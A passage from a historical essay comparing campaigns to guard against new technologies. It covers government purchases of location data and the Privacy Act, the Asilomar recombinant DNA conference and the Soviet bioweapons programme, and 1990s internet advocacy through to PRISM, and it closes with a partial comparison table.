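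### How a purchase avoids a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a case in which police had obtained 127 days of a man's location records from his phone company, the Supreme Court ruled that they generally needed a warrant. To get one, they must persuade a judge that they have probable cause, meaning good grounds to expect evidence of a crime. An agency can obtain similar information without going to a judge:

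1. A phone app records its user's location. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict the app's maker, which is a private company.
2. The app's maker, or an advertising company it works with, sells the location to a data broker. A law of 1986 stops phone and internet companies from simply giving customer records to the government, but it generally does not cover brokers.
3. The broker combines data from millions of phones and offers it for sale to the public.
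4. An agency buys the data. It has not forced anyone to hand anything over, so its lawyers argue that it has not carried out the kind of search that *Carpenter* was about.
5. The agency treats the data as publicly available information, for which its internal rules are looser, and looks through it for the people or places that interest it.

The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant to buy commercial data for intelligence purposes. The 2022 panel found that the intelligence agencies as a group had no formal position on the question. The Privacy Act may apply once an agency starts keeping files on named Americans, but the exemptions for police and intelligence work weaken it. An agency might search for every phone near a building, which resembles the searches by description that worried the commission in 1977.

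The Constitution restricts the American government more than other buyers of data because the government can arrest people in the United States and the other buyers cannot. Defenders of government purchases can reasonably ask why agencies should be unable to buy what any company or foreign spy service can, and a ban on those purchases would leave the data on the market. But this is a better argument for restricting the brokers as well than for letting agencies buy freely.

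By late 2026 the law had changed little. The intelligence agencies adopted a common framework in May 2024 with extra requirements for sensitive data (ODNI, 2024), but these are internal rules. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court's permission to get, but the Senate did not vote on it. In March 2026 the FBI told the Senate that it was still buying location data (Techdirt, *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data*, 2026). That November, Sherman was still asking Congress to make federal law enforcement agencies disclose what they buy (*Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, 2026). The government's use of purchased data also came up that year in a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic.

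### Answers to the five questions

The advocates mainly feared the federal government, at first because of one proposed computer and later because of hundreds of existing databanks. They won the Privacy Act, which bound federal agencies and some of their contractors. Private companies came to control most of the new personal data, and the government regained access by paying for it. This is indirect state control, in which a government uses private firms to do what it is barred from doing or unable to do itself. The advocates had also made the second of the three errors described for radio, because they named the right actor but left it another way to gain the same power.

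Congress had plenty of warning. In 1971 Miller described how companies and police exchanged files, and the Senate committee quoted him in the same report where it explained why it was leaving companies out. The HEW committee and the ACLU had both asked Congress to include companies. A rule against using information for a new purpose without consent would have applied to smartphones, even though nobody could have foreseen them.

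The act helped by letting people see and correct many of their federal records. It also gave states and private groups grounds to sue in 2025, when President Trump's Department of Government Efficiency tried to obtain personal data from many agencies. Those lawsuits concerned something close to what Gallagher had feared in 1966, so the advocates were not wrong to worry about the government. But courts have weakened the act. In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), for example, the Supreme Court ruled that people whose records an agency had wrongly disclosed must prove actual damages to collect even the minimum payment. There is less evidence that the act did harm. Agencies could have bought data from brokers without it, but its restrictions on collecting information directly gave them one more reason to do so.

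## 1974 to 1992: Geneticists guard against laboratory accidents

The biologists who first warned about genetic engineering wanted limits on their own work, unlike privacy advocates, who wanted to limit what other people did with computers. The biologists feared that one of them might create a dangerous microbe by accident. They won safety rules for publicly funded laboratories in the United States, but private companies could ignore those rules, and the Soviet Union had already secretly decided to use the new genetics to make weapons.

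### The letter of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to cut DNA with enzymes that leave "sticky" ends, which attach to other pieces cut the same way. They could then join a gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. As the bacterium multiplied, it copied the new gene too. By 1974 researchers had put DNA from frogs and fruit flies into *E. coli*.

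*E. coli* also lives in the human gut, where it can pass genes to other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, gathered a small group the following April, and in July the journal *Science* published their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974).

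The signatories asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

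Many scientists protested the pause, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Time's *DOOMSDAY* compared the pause with the physicists' attempt in 1939 to keep atomic research from Germany. The biologists were asking for less than the physicists had, since they wanted a delay of some months in two kinds of experiment and did not need anyone to keep results secret from an enemy.

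### Four days at Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from foreign ones and 21 from the press. The organisers had mainly invited people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA experiments, along with experts on the hazards. A few lawyers came, as did scientists from companies such as Merck and General Electric.

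The participants disagreed about how dangerous the research was. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the letter but now thought everyone should get on with the work, and heckled that nobody could measure the risks. The lawyers warned that if the scientists weren't careful, "there would be others who would step in", as the lawyer Alexander Capron recalled to Michigan Public (2025). On the last day the participants debated a draft statement section by section, voting by show of hands, and nearly all agreed that most research could resume under safeguards.

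The final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), called for stricter safeguards on experiments with higher estimated risk. It combined physical containment, which keeps microbes inside the laboratory, with biological containment, which uses weakened bacteria and plasmids that are unlikely to survive or spread outside it.

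| Estimated risk | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special strains |
| Low | Staff-only access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that might make a spray | Existing strains, until safer ones were available |
| Moderate | Gloves for infectious material, and lower air pressure so that air flows inwards | Strains much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
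| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste | Rigorously tested strains that could grow only in the laboratory |

For example, a researcher could work at the lowest level when joining DNA from bacteria that already swapped genes in nature. Random pieces of DNA from mammals or birds needed the moderate level, because they might contain hidden viruses. The participants agreed to put off some experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes and those using more than 10 litres of culture to make potentially harmful products.

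They expected to start with strict rules and change them as they learned more. Collingridge later advised, similarly, preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

### What the organisers left out

The conference did not discuss weapons. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, explained why in a letter to the US arms control agency that May. Baltimore (1975) wrote that recombinant DNA could produce new agents of biological warfare, but that at Asilomar "we were more concerned about the potential public health consequences". He asked whether the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that countries had begun signing in 1972, covered the new methods. He and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson both thought it did, but Meselson (1976) still wanted an official statement on the record.

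Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, suggests that the treaty appeared to have settled the matter. The organisers may have assumed so, though Baltimore's letter shows that they checked only afterwards. The historian Susan Wright, in a statement quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, argues more harshly that the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses because the conference was meant to support an existing plan for voluntary controls under NIH. This is consistent with the 1974 letter, which had already included a request to NIH for guidelines. But Baltimore raised the question of weapons with the government within three months, which he had little reason to do if he wanted to suppress it.

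The conference's statement included one sentence on commerce, a warning that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems later. According to Cobb, Berg was horrified to learn a few weeks before the meeting that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly moved to patent a basic technique. Its inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed the 1974 letter. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

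Ethical and legal concerns were one of the five subjects on the programme, although critics sometimes say that the organisers ignored ethics too. The recommendations, however, dealt only with safety.

### Whom the NIH guidelines bound

NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They governed its own laboratories and those of researchers it funded through grants or contracts. NIH merely expected other laboratories to adopt them (NIH, 1976). Other federal agencies later agreed to require the researchers they funded to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

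A company spending its own money could do as it liked. Government lawyers concluded that the president could not bind private laboratories by executive order unless a statute allowed it. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended new legislation, and Congress considered several bills but passed none.

Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson had already founded Genentech in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out, to make medicines with the new methods. The company followed the guidelines voluntarily, and in 1978 it announced that it had made human insulin in bacteria. Firms in the new industry had some reason to cooperate, since a scandal might have led Congress to act, but they worried about telling the government what they were doing. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* acknowledges that the law did not adequately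 keep this information from their competitors.

### The Soviet programme

The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in November 1969. The Soviet Union had run one since 1928, but some time between 1969 and 1971 its leaders decided to build a much larger programme around the new genetics, according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Biologists published the first recombinant DNA experiments only in 1972, so the Soviet leaders based their decision on where they expected the science to go.

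Zilinskas gives much of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the country's ruling committee. Ovchinnikov worried that Soviet biology was falling behind, and apparently concluded that the quickest way to get money for it was to stress its military uses. Former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author that Ovchinnikov had little interest in weapons. This history depends heavily on such interviews because Russia still keeps the main documents secret, but the scientists who talked lacked the clearances to know about top-level decisions.

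The scientists also had to attend briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Fear of a rival's programme helped to justify work that continued after the rival had stopped, as fear of a German atomic bomb had after 1942. American agencies had encouraged the Soviet belief by sending false reports of a secret programme through a double agent until mid-1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, concludes from his interviews with Soviet officials that these reports did not influence the decision.

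The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, months after its leaders had approved the expansion. The treaty took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It banned countries from developing or keeping biological weapons, but American and Soviet negotiators had removed inspections from the British draft, so countries had no reliable way to detect violations.

Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to be civilian. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in the whole programme, which also involved the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the programme employed 25,000 to 32,000 people at its peak. The new methods had changed the research, but in 1990 the weapons in the Soviet stockpile still contained genetically unmodified microbes.

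In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk made Western governments suspicious, because a military biological facility stood just upwind. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons system. In August 1990 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, still told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman 2010) reproduces his talking points.

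President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. That April he outlawed such work by decree, and in September Russia promised to let foreign experts visit non-military sites, according to the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992). Talks about visits to military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Russian officials have since gone back to saying the programme was purely defensive.

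Soviet scientists had attended Asilomar. A. A. Bayov, who directed the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Institute of Molecular Biology, led their delegation, according to a photograph caption from the National Library of Medicine. Cobb writes that the delegates "were involved" in the weapons programme but gives no details. Several of the academy's institutes worked for the programme. None of this shows that the delegates took ideas home from the conference, and the Soviet leadership had made its decision more than three years earlier.

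### Could Asilomar have done more?

The scientists had set out to make laboratory work safe, and they largely succeeded. By the early 1980s nobody had found any harm from genetic engineering. NIH had relaxed its guidelines in stages from 1978 and the expected accidents still did not happen, so the precautions may not have been the reason. The Sverdlovsk anthrax had in fact escaped from the military facility, so people did die in the kind of accident the geneticists feared, but the microbe was unmodified and NIH had no authority over the weapons plant.

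A conference of scientists could not have constrained a secret state programme. Inspections might have done so, but governments had left them out of the treaty three years earlier. A public session on weapons could even have backfired, because Soviet generals might have taken it as proof of an American weapons plan. Zilinskas thinks the Soviet military tended to read American articles about possible new weapons as signs of official policy. The organisers could still have asked their question about the treaty before the conference and published the answer.

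This defence is weaker for commerce, because the companies were not secret and some had sent scientists to the meeting. The participants could have recommended that the rules cover everyone doing the same experiment, whoever paid for it. Only Congress could have made the rules binding on everyone, but that would have been easier in 1975, before Genentech existed.

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the anniversary of the 1975 meeting, and this time the organisers put biological weapons on the agenda. Cobb, who took part in the 2025 debates, listed weapons and money among the subjects neglected in 1975 that later proved important. He also argued that people should debate a technology before it is commercialised, because afterwards it is too late to do much.

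The 2025 meeting also had gaps. It barely discussed experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, although the organisers had wanted to. The meeting covered so many subjects that the participants could not agree on one statement and published 27 separate ones. The 1975 organisers could fairly argue that their narrow agenda had helped them reach a decision.

### Five answers for genetic engineering

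1. **Whom did the advocates fear?** They mainly feared mistakes by researchers like themselves. Many also feared that the federal government would impose harsher rules if they did nothing.
2. **What guard did they win, and whom did it bind?** They won the NIH guidelines, which bound researchers who took NIH money and later those who took other federal money.
3. **Who came to control the technology?** Companies controlled most of the products, and the Soviet government ran its own weapons research. Neither took over the whole field, since university laboratories everywhere went on using the methods, so this case fits the pattern less neatly than radio or databanks.
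4. **Did anyone at the time name that actor?** Partly. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had warned a disarmament conference in 1970 that molecular biology could lead to new weapons, and Baltimore raised the danger again in 1975, but neither singled out the Soviet Union. The Asilomar statement mentioned industry without proposing rules for it.
5. **Did the guard help, fail or do harm?** It probably helped to prevent accidents, at the price of delaying some useful research, and it gave companies a standard that they could adopt voluntarily. That may have made a binding law seem less urgent. It had no effect on the Soviet programme, which it was never meant to stop.

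## 1985 to 2019: Internet advocates defend users against governments

The programmers, lawyers and hobbyists who first campaigned about the internet mostly wanted governments to leave them alone, whereas the geneticists at Asilomar had asked for rules on their own work. During the 1990s the internet campaigners fought American officials over seized computers, encryption and online speech, and won most of the important fights. Their victories protected internet users from the state, but also helped the companies that hosted what users wrote. By 2013 a few of those companies held a large share of the world's private messages, and the US government was collecting messages from them.

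### Raids on bulletin boards

Before the web, many people went online by dialling into a bulletin board, a computer that a hobbyist or small business ran so that callers could exchange messages and files. In 1990 the US Secret Service seized bulletin boards as evidence while investigating computer break-ins. In Operation Sundevil, agents took more than 40 computers and 23,000 disks from teenagers in 14 cities, according to Barlow (1990).

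On 1 May 1990 an FBI agent visited John Perry Barlow, a Wyoming rancher and Grateful Dead lyricist, to ask about stolen Apple software. The agent knew so little about computers that Barlow spent three hours explaining what the crime might be before he could show that he hadn't committed it. Barlow described the visit on an online forum, where Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, read about it. The FBI had visited Kapor too. In July the two men announced the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which would defend civil liberties online. Much of its early money came from Kapor, Steve Wozniak of Apple and John Gilmore of Sun Microsystems, all of whom had done well in the computer business.

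Their first big case concerned Steve Jackson Games, a small publisher in Texas. The Secret Service was looking for a document about the emergency telephone system, which someone had copied from the phone company BellSouth. Agents took the publisher's computers, found no copy, and kept the machines so long that Jackson laid off nearly half his staff. When he got them back, he found that someone had opened and deleted his customers' private email. EFF helped him sue. The courts found that the agents had broken the law on stored messages, but refused to treat the seizure as a wiretap, which would have brought stricter rules. EFF therefore slightly overstates the result when it credits the case with establishing that email deserves at least as much protection as a telephone call.

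Craig Neidorf, a student who had published the BellSouth document in his electronic magazine, faced up to 60 years in prison. Prosecutors dropped the case after four days of trial, when it became clear that anyone could legally obtain the same information.

### The Clipper chip

The next fight was over encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century, few people outside governments had strong encryption. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that gave each person two related keys. Anyone could scramble a message with a person's public key, but only that person's private key could unscramble it, so strangers could write to each other securely without first meeting to agree on a secret.

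Officials who relied on wiretaps disliked this. On 16 April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which manufacturers would put into telephones. According to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), the chip encrypted calls with a strong but secret method chosen by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The government would keep a copy of every chip's key, split between two agencies so that neither could listen on its own. Each call also carried data that identified the key investigators needed. With legal authority, they could obtain both halves of the key and decrypt the call.

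The scheme was voluntary, though the government planned to buy enough of the phones to make them the standard. Critics suspected, with some reason, that a ban on other encryption would follow. According to EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, FBI documents released later show that the Bureau thought such a system had to be compulsory.

The cypherpunks, a group of programmers and cryptographers who began meeting in California in 1992, were among the fiercest opponents. Gilmore belonged to both the group and EFF. Ramiro and de Queiroz (2022) note in *Cypherpunk* that the group's mailing list attracted everyone from anarcho-capitalists to socialists, but its members agreed that the state should not restrict encryption. They preferred writing software to lobbying, because any government would find it hard to withdraw a program that thousands of people had copied.

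Like the cypherpunks, a coalition that included Apple, IBM and Microsoft opposed the plan, and it wrote to President Clinton to say so. Only two of the 320 comments in a public consultation were favourable, and in a March 1994 poll 80 percent of Americans opposed the chip. A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could keep the chip's encryption while disabling the government's access. The chip failed, although officials kept proposing similar schemes for several years.

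As with the Navy's radio bill, the activists' influence is hard to separate from that of their business allies. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the decisive objection came from industry, which warned that the policy would hold back the American technology sector abroad.

In 1994 the FBI got a law requiring telephone companies to keep their networks easy to tap, but privacy advocates won an important concession. The companies would not have to decrypt customers' messages unless they had supplied the encryption themselves and still held the keys. Few people worried much about that exception, but Google and Facebook later held the keys to most of their users' messages.

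### Code as speech

American law also treated encryption software as a munition, so exporting it without a licence was a crime. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to post an encryption program on the internet, where foreigners could read it. The State Department told him he would need an arms dealer's licence and that it would refuse him one.

EFF recruited a young lawyer, Cindy Cohn, who argued that a computer program was speech and that the licence was therefore censorship. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed. It soon withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but that September the White House announced that it would lift nearly all the limits on exporting retail encryption products. EFF credits its lawsuit for the change. Kehl and colleagues also point to industry's forecasts of billions of dollars in lost sales, and to evidence that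 foreigners could already buy strong encryption elsewhere.

Cohn, who later ran EFF, called this "as close to a clean win as we had" in *Cindy Cohn on How to Sustain the Fight Against Authoritarianism* (Hendrix, 2026). It let ordinary people send private messages and made online shopping and banking safe enough to become large businesses.

### Barlow's Declaration and the protection of hosts

On 8 February 1996 Clinton signed a telecommunications law that included the Communications Decency Act. The act made it a crime to send "indecent" material to children online, or to display it where they could see it. Websites had no reliable way to tell children from adults, so their owners could obey only by removing the material for everyone.

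Barlow was at the World Economic Forum in Davos that day. He left a party, "a little drunk" by his own account, and wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. He told the world's governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather" (reprinted in Boyle 2019, *The Past and Future of the Internet*). He said internet users would deal with real wrongs through their own social contract, and that laws about property and identity did not apply online because they were "based on matter". Cohn (2019), in *Inventing the Future*, recalls worrying at the time that this was wrong, because every user had a body that some government could arrest.

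The Declaration attacked the old publishing and entertainment industries, which wanted governments to extend copyright online, but it did not discuss internet companies.

In June 1997, in *Reno v. ACLU*, the Supreme Court struck down the ban on indecent material. EFF was one of the plaintiffs. The Court held that online speech deserved as much constitutional protection as print, and more than broadcasting.

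Another part of the same act, which became section 230, survived. Congress used it to reverse a 1995 New York ruling that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for what a user wrote because it moderated its discussion boards. Under that ruling, a service that removed some bad posts risked more than one that ignored them all. Under section 230, an online service would not count as the publisher of something another person had written, and it could remove posts in good faith without becoming liable for the rest. These protections did not cover federal criminal law or copyright. In 1998 another law gave services similar protection from copyright damages, provided they removed material when the copyright owner complained.

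EFF defended these rules because it wanted small hosts to survive. Someone who ran a discussion board in a spare bedroom could not check every message or pay for a lawsuit. But neither law set a limit on a host's size. Facebook and YouTube, which started in 2004 and 2005, could publish posts from millions of users without checking them first. Courts generally applied the same immunity when a platform ranked and recommended those posts to keep people looking at advertisements.

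Cohn complained that by 2019 the biggest companies were backing away from legal protections that had helped them grow. They could afford lawyers and moderators, but a new competitor would still need the immunity. Repealing the immunity might therefore strengthen the firms its critics most wanted to restrain.

### The gap in the free software licence

The free software movement had worried about companies since the 1980s. Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded the Free Software Foundation in 1985. He objected to companies that sold programs without the source code, the version that people can read and edit. Without it, customers could not find out exactly what a program did or change it.

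His main safeguard was the GNU General Public License, first published in 1989. A programmer who releases software under this licence lets anyone use, copy and change it. Anyone who distributes a copy must make the source code, including any changes, available to the people who receive it and let them share it on the same terms. A company therefore could not improve the program and sell the result as a closed product. Linux, the operating system that now runs most internet servers, moved to the licence in 1992.

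This worked well while people bought software on disks, but less well for web services. A company could alter a free program and run it on its own servers. Customers used the program through their browsers and never received a copy, so the company owed them no source code. Google, for example, ran its search engine on modified versions of Linux and could legally keep its changes private.

The Affero licence was written to close this gap. A company called Affero published the first version in 2002, and the Free Software Foundation published its own in 2007. Under the foundation's version, anyone who modifies a program it covers and lets people use it over a network must offer those users the modified source code. A company that runs the program unchanged does not have this duty. The licence also applies only to programs whose authors have chosen it. Linux kept the older licence, and Google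 forbids its staff to use software under the Affero licence.

Using the Affero licence for every free program might not have done much to limit the platforms' power. With a copy of Facebook's code, users could have started a rival site, but their friends and old messages would still have been on Facebook. The licence gives people rights over software, while much of a platform's power comes from its users and the data it holds about them.

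### How companies took over an open network

Benkler (2019) wrote in *A Political Economy of Utopia?* that "Facebook runs over TCP/IP and WiFi." He meant that the company had built its service on technical standards that anyone may use. These standards let Facebook reach the public without a telephone company's permission, but did not require it to be equally open with its competitors.

The most convincing explanation of what happened next is the platforms' convenience. The UnPopulist's *How the Internet Became a Tool for Domination and Control* describes how, by the mid-2000s, users were complaining that there was too much to read online. They could have managed this themselves with personal websites and software that collected updates from their favourite sites, but most people let platforms choose for them. Each new user made a platform more useful to the others and harder to leave. Advertising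 paid for the service, and the more a company knew about its users, the more it could charge advertisers.

The advocates' priorities helped companies avoid privacy regulation. Cohen argues in *Internet Utopianism and the Practical Inevitability of Law* (2019) that they ranked openness above privacy, saw stricter data rules as a threat to the internet, and trusted well-informed users to look after themselves. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for a law protecting the privacy of online customers, but Congress did not pass one. The Privacy Act of 1974 covered federal agencies, so it did not restrict search engines.

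The missing law does not by itself explain the platforms' dominance. In 1995 the European Union adopted privacy rules that covered companies, and Google and Facebook still became dominant there. This suggests that the platforms would have grown very large in America even if the advocates had won a privacy law. But European regulators enforced their rules weakly for many years, so the comparison doesn't show that such a law would have been useless.

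### What PRISM revealed

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of secret documents. Some of them described PRISM, a programme for collecting messages from nine internet services, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple.

The companies denied that the NSA could search their servers at will, and documents that the government later released largely support them. The first news reports had suggested such access, and an NSA slide described collecting data directly from the servers. To collect messages through PRISM, an analyst chose a foreigner outside the United States and an identifier such as an email address. The government then sent the identifier to the company and ordered it to hand over the messages linked to it. Under a 2008 law, a secret court approved the general procedures once a year, but not each target. The agency also received messages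 from any Americans who wrote to the target. According to a 2011 court opinion, the agency collected more than 250 million internet communications a year under this law, about 91 percent of them through PRISM.

The encryption the cypherpunks had fought for did little to prevent this. When someone uses email in a browser, encryption protects the messages from spies tapping the cable between the user and the company. The company then decrypts the messages to display them, search them and filter out spam. It therefore had readable copies, and it had to obey orders from American authorities.

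This was indirect state control, but it worked differently from the data purchases that had weakened the Privacy Act. The government bought location data from brokers who were free to refuse, while PRISM relied on legal compulsion. In both cases, a company had already gathered information that officials would have struggled to collect themselves. Snowden's documents also showed that the government had asked technology companies for secret ways around encryption, and Cohn said that some of these attempts seemed to have worked.

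In 2014 an independent federal oversight board concluded that the law clearly authorised PRISM and that the programme had produced valuable intelligence, but the board was uneasy about agencies searching the collected data for information about Americans. The cypherpunks' methods still worked where companies allowed them. After the disclosures, more services adopted end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient hold the keys, although it does not necessarily hide who is writing to whom. In September 2014 Apple announced that its phones would encrypt their contents by default. The FBI's director complained that this would place people beyond the law, much as officials had in 1993.

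### Benkler's five failure modes

Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, had spent much of his career arguing that people could free themselves from both companies and governments by producing things in common. Wikipedia and free software were his best examples. In his 2019 essay he listed five ways in which this strategy had failed:

1. **Companies and governments are more persistent than loose groups of users.** Telephone and cable companies' WiFi networks overshadowed the ones that volunteers had built. Apple's app store drew most people away from the open web.
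2. **Volunteer projects develop their own elites.** Both Wikipedia and free software have had long arguments about who runs them and why so few women take part.
3. **Open networks also help people who want to do harm.** After campaigns of online harassment, many users wanted a platform or a government to have the power to stop them.
4. **Markets make things that people want.** Streaming services such as Netflix pay for professional films and programmes that amateurs could not easily produce.
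5. **People still need the state.** Only governments can tax and spend on a large scale, and they are needed to limit the power of companies.

Harassment is the hardest of these to reconcile with Barlow's Declaration, in which he promised that users would deal with wrongs themselves. They mostly turned to the platforms instead. Zittrain (2019), in *John Perry Barlow's Call for Persuasion Over Power*, observes that film and record companies demanded intervention in the early days, but by 2019 the demands often came from users. Users who asked Facebook to remove abusive posts were also asking it to decide what other people could say.

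Benkler's point about the state is awkward for the whole movement because advocates had taught a generation of programmers to distrust regulation, and later wanted regulators to restrain Google. These aims are compatible, since a government can protect speech and still enforce competition law, but the Declaration made little distinction between the two.

His list is one participant's judgement, which he did not test against a wider set of projects. He also thought the struggle over who would own the internet's basic resources had been "the right battle for its time".

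### Did the advocates overlook companies?

Cohn defends Barlow and his friends against the common criticism that they were naive and saw only one enemy. She argues that it was reasonable in the 1990s to treat governments as the biggest risk, and the record supports her. Before Google became a company in 1998, the Secret Service had nearly ruined a publisher that it never charged, and Congress had made it a crime to display indecent words where a child might read them.

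Barlow made a bolder claim about his own foresight in a 2015 letter to *The Washington Post*, which Cohn quotes. He said he had known that the internet would become a total surveillance system, and that he had been as uneasy about "the Googles (which didn't exist but predictably would)" as about the NSA. He said he had predicted utopia anyway to give liberty a head start.

This letter came 19 years after the Declaration, and people tend to remember their predictions as better than they were, but some earlier documents support him. In EFF's founding statement, Kapor and Barlow (1990) accused the FBI and Secret Service of "acting at the disposal of large information corporations" and warned that ignorant politicians were giving up their authority to "corporate technocrats". In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993), Eric Hughes told readers not to expect privacy from "governments, corporations,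 or other large, faceless organizations".

The corporations they had in mind were mostly old ones. Officials at Bellcore, a research company owned by the regional telephone companies, had supplied the misleading information behind the Neidorf case, and film and record companies wanted tighter copyright. In November 1990 Barlow called the protection of intellectual property the greatest threat to free expression online. The new internet companies looked like allies, and their founders often came from the same circles. Boidem's *More than just a bit over the top* (2016), a personal column on the Declaration's twentieth anniversary, describes the mistake well when it says that the greater threat came "from within".

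Other writers did see that new companies might become the problem. In August 1995 Benkler drafted a talk that he would give when applying for teaching jobs. It described a possible future in which "a few large information conglomerates" knew people's preferences and weaknesses so well that they could influence every choice. He thought the likely outcome lay somewhere between this and utopia. A job talk would not have reached many activists, but three published works could have:

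- Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, in *The Californian Ideology* (1995), attacked the belief that free markets and new technology would liberate everyone. They pointed out that public money had built much of the internet, and they expected unregulated markets to widen the gap between rich and poor.
- James Boyle, in *Foucault in Cyberspace* (1997), argued that internet libertarians paid too little attention to private power. He also warned that a state could get around limits on its own authority by making companies and technology enforce its wishes.
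- Lawrence Lessig, in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), argued that software controls behaviour much as laws do. Businesses were redesigning the internet to make people easier to identify and control, and keeping the government out would leave those businesses in charge.

Boyle came closest to predicting PRISM. One of his examples was a proposal to make internet providers liable for their customers' copyright violations, which would have pushed them to spy on those customers. The immunity for hosts that EFF defended partly addressed this danger, because a government cannot easily use the threat of lawsuits to turn a host into a censor if nobody can sue the host. The advocates therefore guarded against one kind of indirect state control, but they had no comparable protection against a secret order for data.

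Some people who saw the danger from companies still did not support strict rules. Cohen cites Lessig's book as an example of the attitude that put openness ahead of privacy regulation, because Lessig preferred to give people property rights in their data.

The advocates therefore knew about corporate power but did little to limit the kind that mattered most later. This was partly because they had few resources. EFF expected to spend only about $220,000 in 1990, and it had urgent court cases. It had also fought the Clipper chip alongside large technology companies and taken money from people who had grown rich in the industry. There is no sign that donors told it what to say, but a campaign to restrict what internet companies could collect would have strained a useful alliance.

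### How the internet case answers the five questions

Barlow, EFF and the cypherpunks mainly feared the American government. They won court rulings and policy changes that restricted what officials could seize, censor or ban, and a legal immunity that protected hosts from private lawsuits over what their users posted. Companies came to control most of what people did online, and the government used them to regain some of the access that encryption had threatened. Benkler, Boyle and others had warned of this before Google was large. The free software movement did fear companies, but its licence bound only those who distributed a program. Companies avoided its terms by running programs on their own servers, so the movement had identified the right actor but missed another way for companies to gain the same power.

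The safeguards did a lot of good. Without them, American websites might have had to remove anything unsuitable for children, and the police might have held a key to every telephone. Anyone can still inspect and improve free software. The harm is harder to measure because the platforms had so many other advantages, but they saved large legal expenses through host immunity and large technical expenses through free software, and neither required them to give users any control in return.

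## What the five cases share and how much they can prove

The campaigns over radio, the atomic bomb, databanks, genetic engineering and the internet ended in roughly similar ways, but they differ a good deal in the details:

| Case | Whom did the advocates fear? | What guard did they win, and whom did it bind? | Who came to control the technology? | Did anyone at the time name that actor? | Did the guard help, fail or do harm? |
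|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | The US Navy | Defeat of the Navy's monopoly bill, which left companies free | RCA, then the NBC and CBS networks | Partly: Daniels warned of a private monopoly, but clear warnings about the networks came after 1928 | It stopped the Navy but pushed naval officers towards RCA |
| Atomic bomb | Nazi Germany, then the US Army | Secrecy and an American bomb against Germany; a civilian commission in place of the army | The president, with Congress and the AEC | Hardly anyone in 1939; Szilard's petition did in 1945 | Secrecy probably helped a little; civilian control did not limit the stockpile |
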